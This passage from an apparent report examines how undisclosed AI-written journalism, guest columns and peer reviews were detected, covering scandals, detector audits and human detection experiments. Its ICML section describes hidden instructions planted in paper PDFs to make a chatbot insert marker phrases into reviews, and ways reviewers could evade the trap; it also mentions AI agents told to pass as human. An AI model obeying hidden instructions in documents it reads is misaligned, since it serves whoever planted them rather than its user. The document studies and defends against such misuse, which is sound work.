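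Hune-Brown started writing to people whom Goldiee had quoted in earlier articles. A 2024 story about climate change memes, on the non-profit site Outrider, quoted Juliet Pinto of Pennsylvania State University as a professor of psychology. Pinto replied that she taught a different subject and had not spoken to any reporter about that research. Outrider removed the story after Hune-Brown got in touch, between ten and 22 months after publishing it. The Journal of the Law Society of Scotland took down a September 2025 article on 31 October, and The Guardian took down a personal essay after about a month. These differences are weak evidence of how well each outlet checked, because all the articles came down as a result of one investigation, and the delay depended mostly on how old each article was when the investigation began.

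The replies Hune-Brown received help explain why nobody had complained. Elaine Sutherland, a law professor, was sure she had never spoken to Goldiee, but said the quote was "the sort of thing I might say". Sally Augustin, whom Goldiee had quoted in the design magazine Dwell, could not remember an interview, couldn't rule one out, and was happy with the words anyway. The Scottish journal's editor had seen no warning signs because the quotes were what he would have expected those people to say. Language models are good at producing the expected remark, so their quotes get past an editor who checks only whether they sound plausible, and sometimes past the person who supposedly said them.

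Goldiee's use of AI is strongly suspected but unproven. She hung up when Hune-Brown told her about Sutherland's denial, and she has not answered him since. Her byline goes back to 2022 and appears on at least one article published before ChatGPT's release, and a publicist confirmed that she had interviewed the actor Nico Santos. The Vox Media site PS had previously removed two of her pieces for borrowing too much from other publications, again with a note that mentioned only the site's standards. Its former editor told Hune-Brown he was the third editor in a couple of months to ask about her.

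Peter Vandermeersch, by contrast, confirmed that he had used AI. He had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and later ran the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis, before becoming the company's fellow in journalism and society. According to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026), he had written 53 pieces since taking up the fellowship in October 2025, and 15 of them contained fake quotes. Menno van den Bos, a freelancer reporting for NRC, found the fake quotes by looking up the articles and studies Vandermeersch cited and contacting the people he quoted. Seven people told NRC they had never said the words attributed to them (Euronews, 2026).

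One of Vandermeersch's posts discussed an issue of the Columbia Journalism Review and attributed invented remarks to eight people. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) is by one of the eight, who spent some time trying to find out when she might have made the remark attributed to her. He said he had asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini to summarise reports and had then written from the summaries. The AI therefore did the reading part of his job, and the traces it left in his own prose were quotes that no source contained.

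None of the 15 could have gone unnoticed by others for more than about five months, from October to NRC's findings in March 2026. According to Tobitt, Vandermeersch said he had realised late in 2025 that two articles contained AI-generated quotes and had not corrected them, so for the last few months of the delay, the only person who knew also had the most to lose by disclosing it.

### Real writers under their own names

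Identity checks could not have caught Vandermeersch, and they cannot catch any other contributor who is who they claim to be. In such cases, readers have to find signs of AI use in the text.

In March 2026, Crikey, an Australian news site that bans AI in its journalism, published an article on ethical influence by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to the country's deputy prime minister. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of it. Crikey took the article down the day after publishing it, once Tarnawsky had confirmed some use of ChatGPT. It also removed three earlier pieces in the same series, which had been online since February and March. Tobitt mentions no public complaint about those pieces. Crikey seems to have acted because an expert happened to read the fourth article and was willing to object in public.

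How much the AI contributed is in dispute. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes improve her phrasing, which would make this a case of AI editing, very different from the Blanchard case. Crikey admitted that it had not sent her its rules beforehand, so she may not have meant to hide anything.

The New York Times took longer to learn about AI use in freelance critic Alex Preston's review of the novel *Watching Over Her*. TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026) reports that the review was published on 6 January 2026 and that in late March a reader pointed out similarities to a Guardian review from the previous August. Preston told the paper that he had used an AI tool on his draft and had not noticed the Guardian's material in the result. IBTimes UK's *The New York Times Drops Freelancer After AI-Generated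 Book Review Copies Guardian* (2026) dates the editors' note to 30 March, so disclosure came 83 days after publication.

The reader had noticed copying, and the paper learned about the AI only when it asked Preston about the copying. If the tool had rephrased the Guardian's sentences more thoroughly, the review would probably still be online without a note. Few people read two newspapers' reviews of the same translated novel closely enough to compare them, so 83 days may even be a quick detection.

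### *Shy Girl*: months of doubt before the publisher acted

In these cases the editors acted within hours or days of taking a doubt seriously. Hachette, one of the largest book publishers, took much longer to act on *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Mia Ballard had self-published in February 2025.

The doubts became public in the middle of that year. According to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026), a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor complained that almost every noun had an adjective, that action after action came with a simile, and that descriptions kept coming in threes. The discussion spread to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Hachette nevertheless released the novel in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for the following spring. According to The Washington Times (2026), it cancelled that edition and withdrew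 the British one in March 2026, a day after The New York Times presented it with evidence of AI use. By then, the doubts had been public for about eight or nine months.

Hachette may have known about the argument for much of that time. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) quotes an industry consultant who finds it hard to believe that nobody involved with the book had seen the discussion, since online chatter is the main reason for a publisher to buy a self-published novel. This is a reasonable guess about how publishers work. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told the magazine that Hachette became concerned once readers and reviewers pushed back.

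Ballard denies using AI to write the book. She told The New York Times that the writing was her own, that a friend who edited it had used generative AI without her knowledge, and that she was taking legal action. In a YouTube comment reproduced by the Daily Dot, she said the accusations had begun after she used the same person for a novella and for early versions of *Shy Girl*. If her account is true, she was deceived before Hachette was. Reddit users replied that an author would surely have rejected such heavy changes to her style, and noted that she never named the editor. How the book was written is still disputed.

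The detection latency for *Shy Girl* therefore can't be calculated, because there is a date of suspicion but no confirmation. The clues in its style started an argument but were too weak to settle it. A wrong accusation can also do lasting harm to a writer, and Noorda asks how authors who haven't used AI are supposed to prove it. Crikey had an easier decision because it had only one web article to remove and the writer answered when asked.

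### Clues and discoverers in Press Gazette's list

The 18 September 2026 version of Tobitt's running list had 30 entries. They include most of the publishers' own substitutions, such as CNET's, as well as cases like Blanchard's. The entries divide as follows by the main clue to the problem that each describes, or by the earliest clue if the entry gives an order.

| Clue | Entries |
|---|---|
| Provenance (invented biography, untraceable author, wrong payment details) | 12 |
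| Factual error or false quote | 7 |
| Leftover chatbot text | 3 |
| Detector result | 2 |
| Style | 1 |
| Another clue, or none given | 5 |

Journalists at other outlets made the discovery in eight entries, the publication's own staff in four, and readers or outside commentators in four. In two more, someone whose name or work the article had used noticed the problem. One was the Dutch novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss, who saw that Harper's Bazaar had got the plot of his book wrong, asked ChatGPT about it, and received a similar answer. The remaining 12 entries don't make clear who noticed first.

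Detectors may have done less than even the two detector entries suggest. The detector Pangram rated a Wall Street Journal column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI, but people on social media were also speculating about the column, and the entry does not show which came first. Pangram rated a Financial Times column by the economist Ricardo Hausmann as 79% AI, but the newspaper said only that the matter had come to its attention. No entry clearly describes a detector finding a case that nobody already suspected.

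Eleven of the 30 entries concern freelancers or guest writers. In five, including the Blanchard, Goldiee and Mississippi Free Press cases, the writers had given false or doubtful accounts of who or where they were. Each of these came to light through a provenance clue, and none of the writers is known to have admitted using AI. The other six, including the Tarnawsky, Preston, Druckenmiller and Hausmann cases, involved real people writing under their own names. None came to light through a provenance clue, and in all six the author or the publication confirmed some use of AI.

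Provenance clues thus lead most directly to impostors, and editors then infer the use of AI. An editor who asked every new contributor for proof of identity would probably have stopped Blanchard, but would still have published Preston's review. Writers like Preston may well outnumber impostors, because pasting a draft into a chatbot takes far less effort than inventing a career.

The counts are rough, and another reader could classify several entries differently. Brown Brothers Media, for example, had both invented bylines and leftover chatbot text, and appears here under provenance. Two entries concern altered images, and two concern fake experts whom journalists quoted. Press Gazette made three of the eight discoveries by outside journalists, so its interest in fake authors and experts probably inflates both that total and the share of provenance clues. The list is also incomplete, omitting,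 for instance, the reporter at the Cody Enterprise in Wyoming covered in *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* (Hanson, 2024).

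## Audits that scan everything: newspapers and peer review

Press Gazette's 30 entries are all cases that somebody noticed and reported. An audit applies the same check to every item, including those nobody has complained about, so it can find far more. A scan of American newspapers flagged 17,059 articles from a single summer. But audits usually have much weaker evidence about each item, often just a detector's score with no interview or admission.

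### One summer of American newspapers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) started with a directory of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 they could reach that had a working news feed. They checked each feed about twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025 and collected 186,507 articles. The detector Pangram then labelled each article as human-written, AI-generated or mixed (some segments look human-written and others look AI-generated).

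Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9% mixed, so about one article in eleven contained AI text. The share was 9.3% at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Among topics, weather had the highest share, at 27.7%. The share was also higher in other languages (31%) than in English (8%). Machine translation does not seem to explain the language gap, because Pangram's average AI score fell when the researchers machine-translated 300 English articles.

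Some of this AI text probably misled nobody. Advance Publications, a newspaper chain, used AI in about three-quarters of its weather stories and discloses this. But when Russell and colleagues read 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, they found only five that disclosed any use of AI, according to the version of their paper published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. When they enlarged the sample to 200, seven did. Of the 100 newspapers in the first sample, 91 had no public policy on AI and two had banned it.

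If those 100 articles are typical, the newspapers in the sample published roughly 9,300 fully AI-generated articles in three months without telling their readers. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because the larger sample took one article per newspaper and so gave little weight to a chain that publishes thousands of labelled forecasts.

The researchers also checked facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. One article put the share of American women on Medicaid at 52%, when the true figure is 19%. Another, about a public meeting, contained quotes that do not appear in the transcript. The Advocate-Messenger ran a history of itself that gave its print schedule as five days a week, though subscribers would know it prints twice a week.

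AI may not have caused all the extra errors in this comparison, because AI articles are more common at small papers, which may check facts less carefully no matter who the writer is. Still, about two-fifths of the AI articles contained false claims, the kind of clue that exposed Cursor's support agent and several freelancers. Such a claim exposes a substitution only if a reader checks it and then wonders how it got there.

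Many of the flagged articles still contained real reporting. Among those with a quotation of more than 50 words, 76% had at least one that Pangram classified as human-written. The reporter may have done the interviews and used a model to write the story around them, or the model may have selected the quotes too.

### Opinion pages

Pangram flagged AI text in 0.71% of the news coverage that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published in the summer of 2025, and in 4.56% of their opinion pieces, a rate 6.4 times as high. Most of the flagged pieces in both groups mixed human and AI writing. Russell and colleagues also scanned 44,803 opinion pieces that the three papers had published since August 2022, and the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

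Guests such as politicians, executives and scientists wrote most of the flagged pieces, while veteran columnists had rates below 0.5%. Guests write outside the newsroom, and an editor who publishes a senator once has little earlier writing to compare with the piece.

A year later the news site Semafor ran a smaller count, after The Wall Street Journal had defended Druckenmiller's use of AI in his column. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reports that Pangram labelled ten of the previous month's 310 guest columns in the same three papers as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16% in all. The 2025 figure of 4.56% included staff columnists, who hardly used AI, so the two figures don't show that AI use more than tripled.

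The three papers had different rules on AI. The Times prohibits using it to develop or draft guest essays, yet published 12 of the flagged columns. The Post, which published 17, requires guests to confirm that they have not used AI to create or manipulate their submissions. The other 21 were in the Journal, whose opinion editor said what matters is whether the argument is the author's own. Neither the Times nor the Post commented on the results for its own columns.

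The provost of Dartmouth College, whose Post column Pangram had rated 100% AI, did reply. He said he had written it from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. If that is true, Pangram can rate a column 100% AI even when most readers would consider it the author's own work. Albergotti was surprised to find so little AI text, and suggested that most guest writers don't want to use models because they write too badly.

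### ICLR 2026: suspicious authors and a public scan

Scientists who submit a paper to a conference expect other experts to review it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, posts these reviews publicly, so outsiders can scan them all. In November 2025, authors began to complain that some of their reviews looked machine-written. One reported that a reviewer had asked 40 AI-generated questions. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a reward to anyone who analysed the conference's submissions, and Pangram took up the offer.

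*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported the results on 18 November. Pangram's EditLens model, which estimates how much AI contributed to a text, rated 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers. Of the 14,174 papers whose outcomes it analysed, 8,108 had at least one review that Pangram rated as fully AI-generated.

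As a negative control, Pangram ran EditLens on all the ICLR reviews from 2022, which reviewers wrote before ChatGPT existed. It rated about one in 1,000 of them as lightly edited by AI, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully generated. Even if it wrongly rated one human review in 10,000 as fully generated, that would account for about eight of the 15,899 reviews that received that rating.

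But no reviewer in 2022 could have asked ChatGPT to polish a review, so the control contains none of the reviews that are hardest to classify, those written by a person and polished by a model. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) built a detector for these reviews in *Sem-Detect*. It splits a review into claims and compares them with the claims in reviews of the same paper written by several language models. The models tend to make the same points as one another, whereas human reviewers raise more points of their own, and those points remain after a model polishes the wording. The researchers ran both detectors on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers.

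| Label | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a human, refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Written by a human | 44% | 34% |

The detectors all flagged AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, but their estimates of how much AI contributed differ. In tests, Sem-Detect mislabelled 35% of purely human reviews as AI-refined, so its 61% figure is probably too high. It also caught only about two-thirds of fully generated reviews when they came from models not represented in its training data. Correcting for that would raise its estimate of the fully generated share from 5% to about 7.5%, still less than a third of Pangram's figure for the same papers. The number of fully generated reviews at ICLR could plausibly be anywhere from about 4,000 to 16,000.

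Authors who received these reviews publicly challenged very few of them. Baumann and colleagues searched all 159,775 comments posted by authors and found 58 accusations that a particular review was AI-generated. Pangram had rated 50 of those reviews as fully generated, about one in 318 of the reviews it flagged. Even if only 4,000 reviews were really generated, authors challenged at most 1.5% of them.

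The other authors' silence is weak evidence that they suspected nothing. An author who insults a reviewer risks a lower score, and ICLR asked authors to report bad reviews in confidential messages, which the search could not cover. Authors also had only about four reviews per paper to compare. In a sample of 2,000 flagged reviews, the most common stock phrase appeared in 0.8%, compared with 0.5% of other reviews, so hardly any author would have seen the same phrase twice.

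Baumann and colleagues treat the accusations as independent support for Pangram's labels. In the flagged cases, authors often cited solid evidence, such as invented references, and one reviewer admitted using ChatGPT. But Pangram had published its verdict on every review online, so some authors may have checked it before making their accusations.

The conference responded the day after the scan. It already required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what they posted. ICLR (2025) threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who had posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references. It said it would use detectors only to decide which reviews to look at first, and would leave the judgement to area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's review.

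In a retrospective the following March, ICLR (2026) said it had run two detectors on all the reviews and alerted area chairs only when both rated a review as entirely generated. Area chairs weighed that result as one sign of low quality among others. The organisers called detector accuracy "far from perfect" and did not want to punish reviewers who made sound judgements and used a model to improve their English. ICLR will drop reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor work.

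### Planted markers at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) could answer a narrower question with much more certainty. It divided its 2026 reviewers into two groups. Under Policy A, reviewers could not use a language model, apart from incidental uses such as a spelling checker. Under Policy B, they could use one to understand the paper and polish the review, but not to judge the paper. Everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said that either policy was fine.

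The organisers then set a trap for reviewers who broke Policy A. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how it worked:

1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to use both phrases in its review.
3. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form would usually paste the two phrases as well.
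4. The organisers searched for the phrases in the reviews written under Policy A.
5. Someone read every flagged review, partly to make sure that the reviewer was not simply pointing out the hidden instruction.

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, had reported higher rates with older models. When the researchers hid an instruction in white text to open the review with an invented citation, the citation appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average. More than 94% of marked reviews kept their marker after a second model paraphrased them.

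Random selection protects innocent reviewers. Suppose the list has N phrases and a human-written review happens to contain m of them. If the organisers draw one phrase for that paper without regard to the review, the chance that it is one of those m is m/N. An AI-text detector may wrongly flag the same person repeatedly because of her style, but here her style can affect only m, which is tiny compared with N. ICML's use of two phrases makes a chance match even less likely. A human review that contained ten of the 170,000 phrases would have about one chance in 320 million of containing both chosen phrases.

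A conference checks tens of thousands of reviews, so it also needs to limit the chance of even one false flag (the family-wise error rate). The usual correction divides the permitted error equally among the reviews. With 10,000 reviews, a list of 1,200 phrases and a 5% limit, the organisers could flag a review only if it contained no more than 0.006 phrases from the list, so they could never flag anything.

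Rao and colleagues instead add up the matches across all the reviews. If the human-written reviews contain, in total, M phrases from a list of N, the chance of any false flag is at most M/N. With M = 60 and N = 110,000, that is about 0.05%. When M is too large, their procedure drops the reviews and phrases that contribute most to it, before looking at which phrases the organisers drew. For ICML, Agarwal and colleagues calculated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged any review.

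The ICML organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model had used one in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of theirs. To be reviewed at ICML, a paper must have an author or colleague nominated as a reviewer, and it can be rejected for that reviewer's misconduct. The organisers therefore rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of the reviewers.

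Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that a reviewer could evade the trap by finding the instruction, rewriting the model's text or using a model that ignored hidden instructions, and that the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. They thought it might catch only the most careless reviewers, those who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer. The 80% rate therefore applies only to chatbots given the PDF, and the share of all rule-breaking reviewers that the markers caught is unknown. The organisers made no claim about the flagged reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews.

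NeurIPS adopted hidden instructions for its own 2026 reviews, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argues that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He also objects that the instructions misled him. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which made the instruction in one paper visible, and he rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it to manipulate their reviews. He withdrew the rejection after finding an instruction in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the papers.

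Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same in each, NeurIPS would lose the protection that ICML got from drawing them at random. A human reviewer could easily write some of the phrases, such as "The claims of the paper". Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and helped devise the method, told The Transmitter that researchers overwhelmingly supported the method because they were tired of pasted reviews.

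### Why 1% at ICML and 21% at ICLR can both be right

The two audits counted different things, so their differing results don't necessarily mean that one is badly wrong, even though the conferences are similar in size and draw on many of the same researchers.

| | ICLR 2026 scan | ICML 2026 markers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews counted | All reviews | Only those under Policy A |
| Rule on AI | Allowed if disclosed | Forbidden |
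| What the check finds | Wording that resembles AI text | Two planted phrases |
| AI reviews it misses | Those whose wording passes as human | Those without the phrases, for any reason |
| Main source of false flags | Human reviews polished by AI | Chance matches, almost none |
| Share flagged | 21% | About 1% |

ICML divided the 795 flagged reviews by all of the conference's reviews, including the Policy B reviews that it did not count, so the share of Policy A reviews flagged must be higher than 1%. Policy A also left out everyone who strongly preferred to use AI, and the reviewers who accepted the policy had promised not to use it.

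To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ICML had 80,000 reviews, half of them under Policy A, and reviewers used a model to write 5% of that half, or 2,000 reviews. If reviewers produced half of those 2,000 by giving a chatbot the marked PDF and pasting its answer unchanged, and the chatbot followed the PDF's instructions 80% of the time, the organisers would find 800 reviews. That is almost exactly the number they did find, but it is only 2% of the Policy A reviews in the example, where the true rate is 5% even though those reviewers had promised not to use AI. Among reviewers free to use it, a rate of 10% or 20% would be unsurprising.

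ICML's result is therefore best read as a minimum. It shows that several hundred reviewers broke a promise, but it doesn't show whether Pangram or Sem-Detect is more accurate about ICLR.

### Relying on one vendor's detector

The newspaper study, Semafor's count and the ICLR scan all used Pangram, as did the NeurIPS chairs who rejected 22 position papers. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) also credits it with helping to expose AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. If Pangram misclassifies some kind of human writing, all of these audits will contain the same mistake, so their agreement does little to confirm their results. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. Bradley Emi, who wrote up the ICLR scan and co-wrote the newspaper study, is a co-founder of Pangram, according to a Business Wire press release.

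In one of the newspaper study's checks on its detector, Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, an error rate of about 0.1%. That is a hundred times the 0.001% that the company reports for news text, perhaps partly because the researchers counted mixed articles as flagged. Even at 0.1%, only about 190 of the 17,059 flags in the scan of 186,507 articles would be false, too few to matter much here.

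Russell and colleagues also ran GPTZero, a rival detector, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero flagged 392 (78%) of the first group and 10 (2%) of the second. At the same rates, it would flag between 6% and 10% of the whole newspaper sample, depending on how it classified the mixed articles. Pangram's figure of 9.1% falls within that range.

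*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) checked peer review without using Pangram. It trained a separate detector on ICLR reviews from 2021 and found that the AI share rose every year from 2022 to 2025. A table in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists what appears to be the same study, with AI shares of about 20% for ICLR in 2025 and 12% for the journal Nature Communications. These results support the trend more than the exact level, because the detector was trained on only 320 ICLR reviews, half human and half generated. As with EditLens's negative control, the training data included no human reviews that a model had polished.

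Old text is also becoming a less reliable control. Rao and colleagues point out that people's writing changes, partly because they read so much AI text, so a detector that never flags a reviewer's writing from 2022 might wrongly flag what the same person writes today. The figures for whether AI was involved at all seem fairly reliable because different detectors roughly agree on them, but those for fully generated text depend heavily on which detector the auditors chose.

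### How long the flagged items had stood

An audit shows how old each flagged item was on the day of the scan. Russell and colleagues released their results in October 2025, when the articles in their summer sample had been public for roughly one to four months. The ICLR reviews had been public for a much shorter time when Pangram scanned them. The reviews were younger because the auditors scanned them sooner, so the difference is not evidence that AI text is easier to notice in peer review than in newspapers. Scans of recent work also cannot find old cases.

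Searches of reporters' archives reveal longer detection delays. Russell and colleagues chose ten experienced reporters who each had at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025, then collected all the other articles by these reporters that they could find online, about 20,000 in total. Pangram flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT's release, but it flagged 15.7% of the articles from 2023, 36.1% from 2024 and 40.4% from 2025. For the heaviest user, the 2025 figure was 90.1%. One flagged article dates from 29 November 2023, so it had been online for nearly 23 months when the study came out.

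None of the ten reporters told their readers about using AI. The researchers chose them for their flagged articles, so their cases are weak evidence about reporters in general, but they do show that a reporter can use AI heavily for two years or more without disclosing it. Someone may still have noticed, since a reader may have complained to an editor, or an editor may have known from the start. The researchers wrote to every reporter in the group who had a public email address, and nobody replied, so these cases remain suspicions.

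The ages also don't show when someone would have noticed without the audit. An article that had gone unnoticed for 23 months might have been noticed the following week or never. Once the researchers publish a list of flagged articles, nobody can find out, because anyone who later questions one may have seen the list.

Peer reviewers were using AI before the complaints of November 2025. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that reviewers had used AI in at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, two conferences before. Specialists who measured AI use therefore knew about it well before most authors objected. ICLR credited its policy of publishing reviews with letting the community see problems "that are only visible at scale".

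ICML had its markers in the papers before the first review arrived, so it did not have to wait for complaints or an outside scan. The organisers removed the 795 reviews while reviewing was still under way. Some of the reviewers then wrote to Agarwal and colleagues to admit they had broken the rule.

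## Experiments: telling when asked, and noticing when not told

ICML's organisers could count violations because they had planted the evidence themselves. Experimenters have a similar advantage because they know which texts came from a model and when people first saw them. Most tell participants that some of the material is AI-made and ask them to identify it. A few have said nothing and waited to see whether anyone noticed.

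### Asking people to tell

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people judged whether text, images or voices came from AI. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the studies' researchers doubted that people did better than chance. In six others, with 916 participants, they concluded that people could tell. Accuracy was statistically above 50% in only two of the 24 results on text, but in all three on voices. CADA's listeners might therefore have done fairly well if someone had asked them whether Thy was real.

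The review probably understates people's accuracy a little. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges, not the number of judgments, so a study with very few judges could hardly ever count as above chance. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the tally does not count this result as above chance. Nor does it count a study in which two expert poets both picked out the AI poem, though that could easily have been luck.

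People often mistake an AI for a human in conversation, even though they can ask it questions, which they can't do with a finished text. In a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants took GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for a human 77% of the time after five-minute conversations. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises similar tests by Jones and Bergen. Judges took GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, for a human in 73% of games when the researchers had given it a persona to play. The older GPT-4 passed as human 49.7% of the time with its best prompt, and real people did so 66% of the time. In an online game with two-minute chats and over 1.5 million players, players recognised the bots 60% of the time.

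These figures depend heavily on the prompt, so they don't measure the model alone. Someone running a real substitution can keep trying prompts until one works, so the higher figures are more relevant.

### Practised judges

Some people are far better at recognizing AI writing. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, who also worked on the newspaper audit. Five people who regularly used language models for writing tasks judged 300 non-fiction articles, and their majority vote was wrong about one. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all released in 2024. Paraphrasing the articles, or prompting the model to write more like a human, did not fool the judges. They looked for words that models overuse, and also considered how clear, original and formal the writing was.

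The majority vote explains part of this result. If five judges were each right 93% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be wrong on about one article in 300, compared with about 21 for a single editor of the same skill.

How people acquire the skill is less clear. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), training with feedback helped participants detect AI text, but the time they had already spent with AI made a negligible difference. Participants started with mistaken ideas, such as that human writing is more readable. People who use a model for their own writing may get a kind of feedback that someone who mostly asks a chatbot for recipes would not, because they know which sentences the model supplied. Few publications can count on a reader like Toby Walsh, the AI professor who complained about the Crikey article.

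### Newer models, and models as judges

People find newer models harder to recognise. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one written by a person and the other by a GPT model. Some participants had to pick the AI's answer and others the human's. The models judged the same kind of pairs. The table gives each judge's d′, which measures how well the judge told the AI's answers from the human ones. Guessing scores 0, and a negative score means the judge tended to pick the wrong answer.

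| Judge and task | Pairs with GPT-4 answers | Pairs with GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, picking the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People, picking the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same GPT model, picking the AI answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same GPT model, picking the human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

A d′ of 0.27 means getting about 55–58% of pairs right, and a d′ of 2 means about 84–92%, depending on the convention used. So people went from fairly good to not much better than guessing on the harder task, while the model went from poor to very good.

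A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation could still separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. People had relied on length with GPT-4, which wrote much longer answers than humans. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, and people made only modest use of the remaining clues. This helps explain how Pangram could flag thousands of newspaper articles that had apparently drawn few complaints.

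AI judges don't always outperform people. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly picked the all-human conversation from a pair 78% of the time. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogue, people were right 73% of the time and nine AI judges averaged 45%. Zhao and colleagues' experiment used GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, so people may well do worse against the leading models of late 2026.

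### Warned and unwarned

In a study by Kober and colleagues, which Ramos reviewed, women exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human experimenter. Those who were warned that their partner might be an AI identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not. The study had only 21 participants, so the true gap could be much smaller. The unwarned women also had to give an answer when the researchers asked, so the 52% does not show how many had noticed anything during the conversation.

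People who haven't been warned can recognise an AI quickly when the clues are strong. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, put 200 paid participants on video calls with AI agents told to present themselves as human. The agents ran on several language models, the newest being GPT-5.4-mini. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and only 1% said they never had. The most common clue was unnatural movement. The agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second between people talking face to face.

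Those answers may exaggerate how fast people were. The researchers asked participants how long it had taken them to realise that they were talking to an AI, which told them that they had been, and some may have remembered a vague unease as a firm conclusion. Participants also carried on after noticing, because they had agreed to a paid task and had no particular reason to stop. The calls contained 13 minutes of speech on average. Outside an experiment, someone who notices and carries on leaves no record of having noticed.

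### A teaching assistant and 33 invented students

The first well-known covert test of this kind took place at Georgia Tech in 2016. Ashok Goel, who taught an online course on AI, added a software assistant called Jill Watson, built on IBM's Watson platform, to the forum where about 300 students asked questions. At first the human assistants checked Jill's answers and posted them. From the end of March, Jill posted answers by itself whenever its confidence level was at least 97%. Goel told the class on 26 April that Jill was software.

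At least one student had wondered on the forum whether Jill was a computer, since this was an AI course, but nobody confirmed it before Goel's announcement. By then the test had run for more than three months, with Jill working unsupervised for about four weeks. Many of the questions were routine ones about assignments, which a human assistant would also have answered fairly mechanically.

In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested examiners in a similar way. They submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students, without telling the markers. The markers raised no concern about 94% of the AI submissions. On average, they marked the AI submissions about half a grade boundary higher than real students' work.

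The markers at Reading missed nearly all the AI-written scripts, although they were much more likely to notice than a radio audience would be. Examiners read closely and have a duty to look for cheating, and ChatGPT had been public for months by the time of these exams. A longer test might have changed little, because markers rarely return to a script once they have graded it.

### The Zurich experiment

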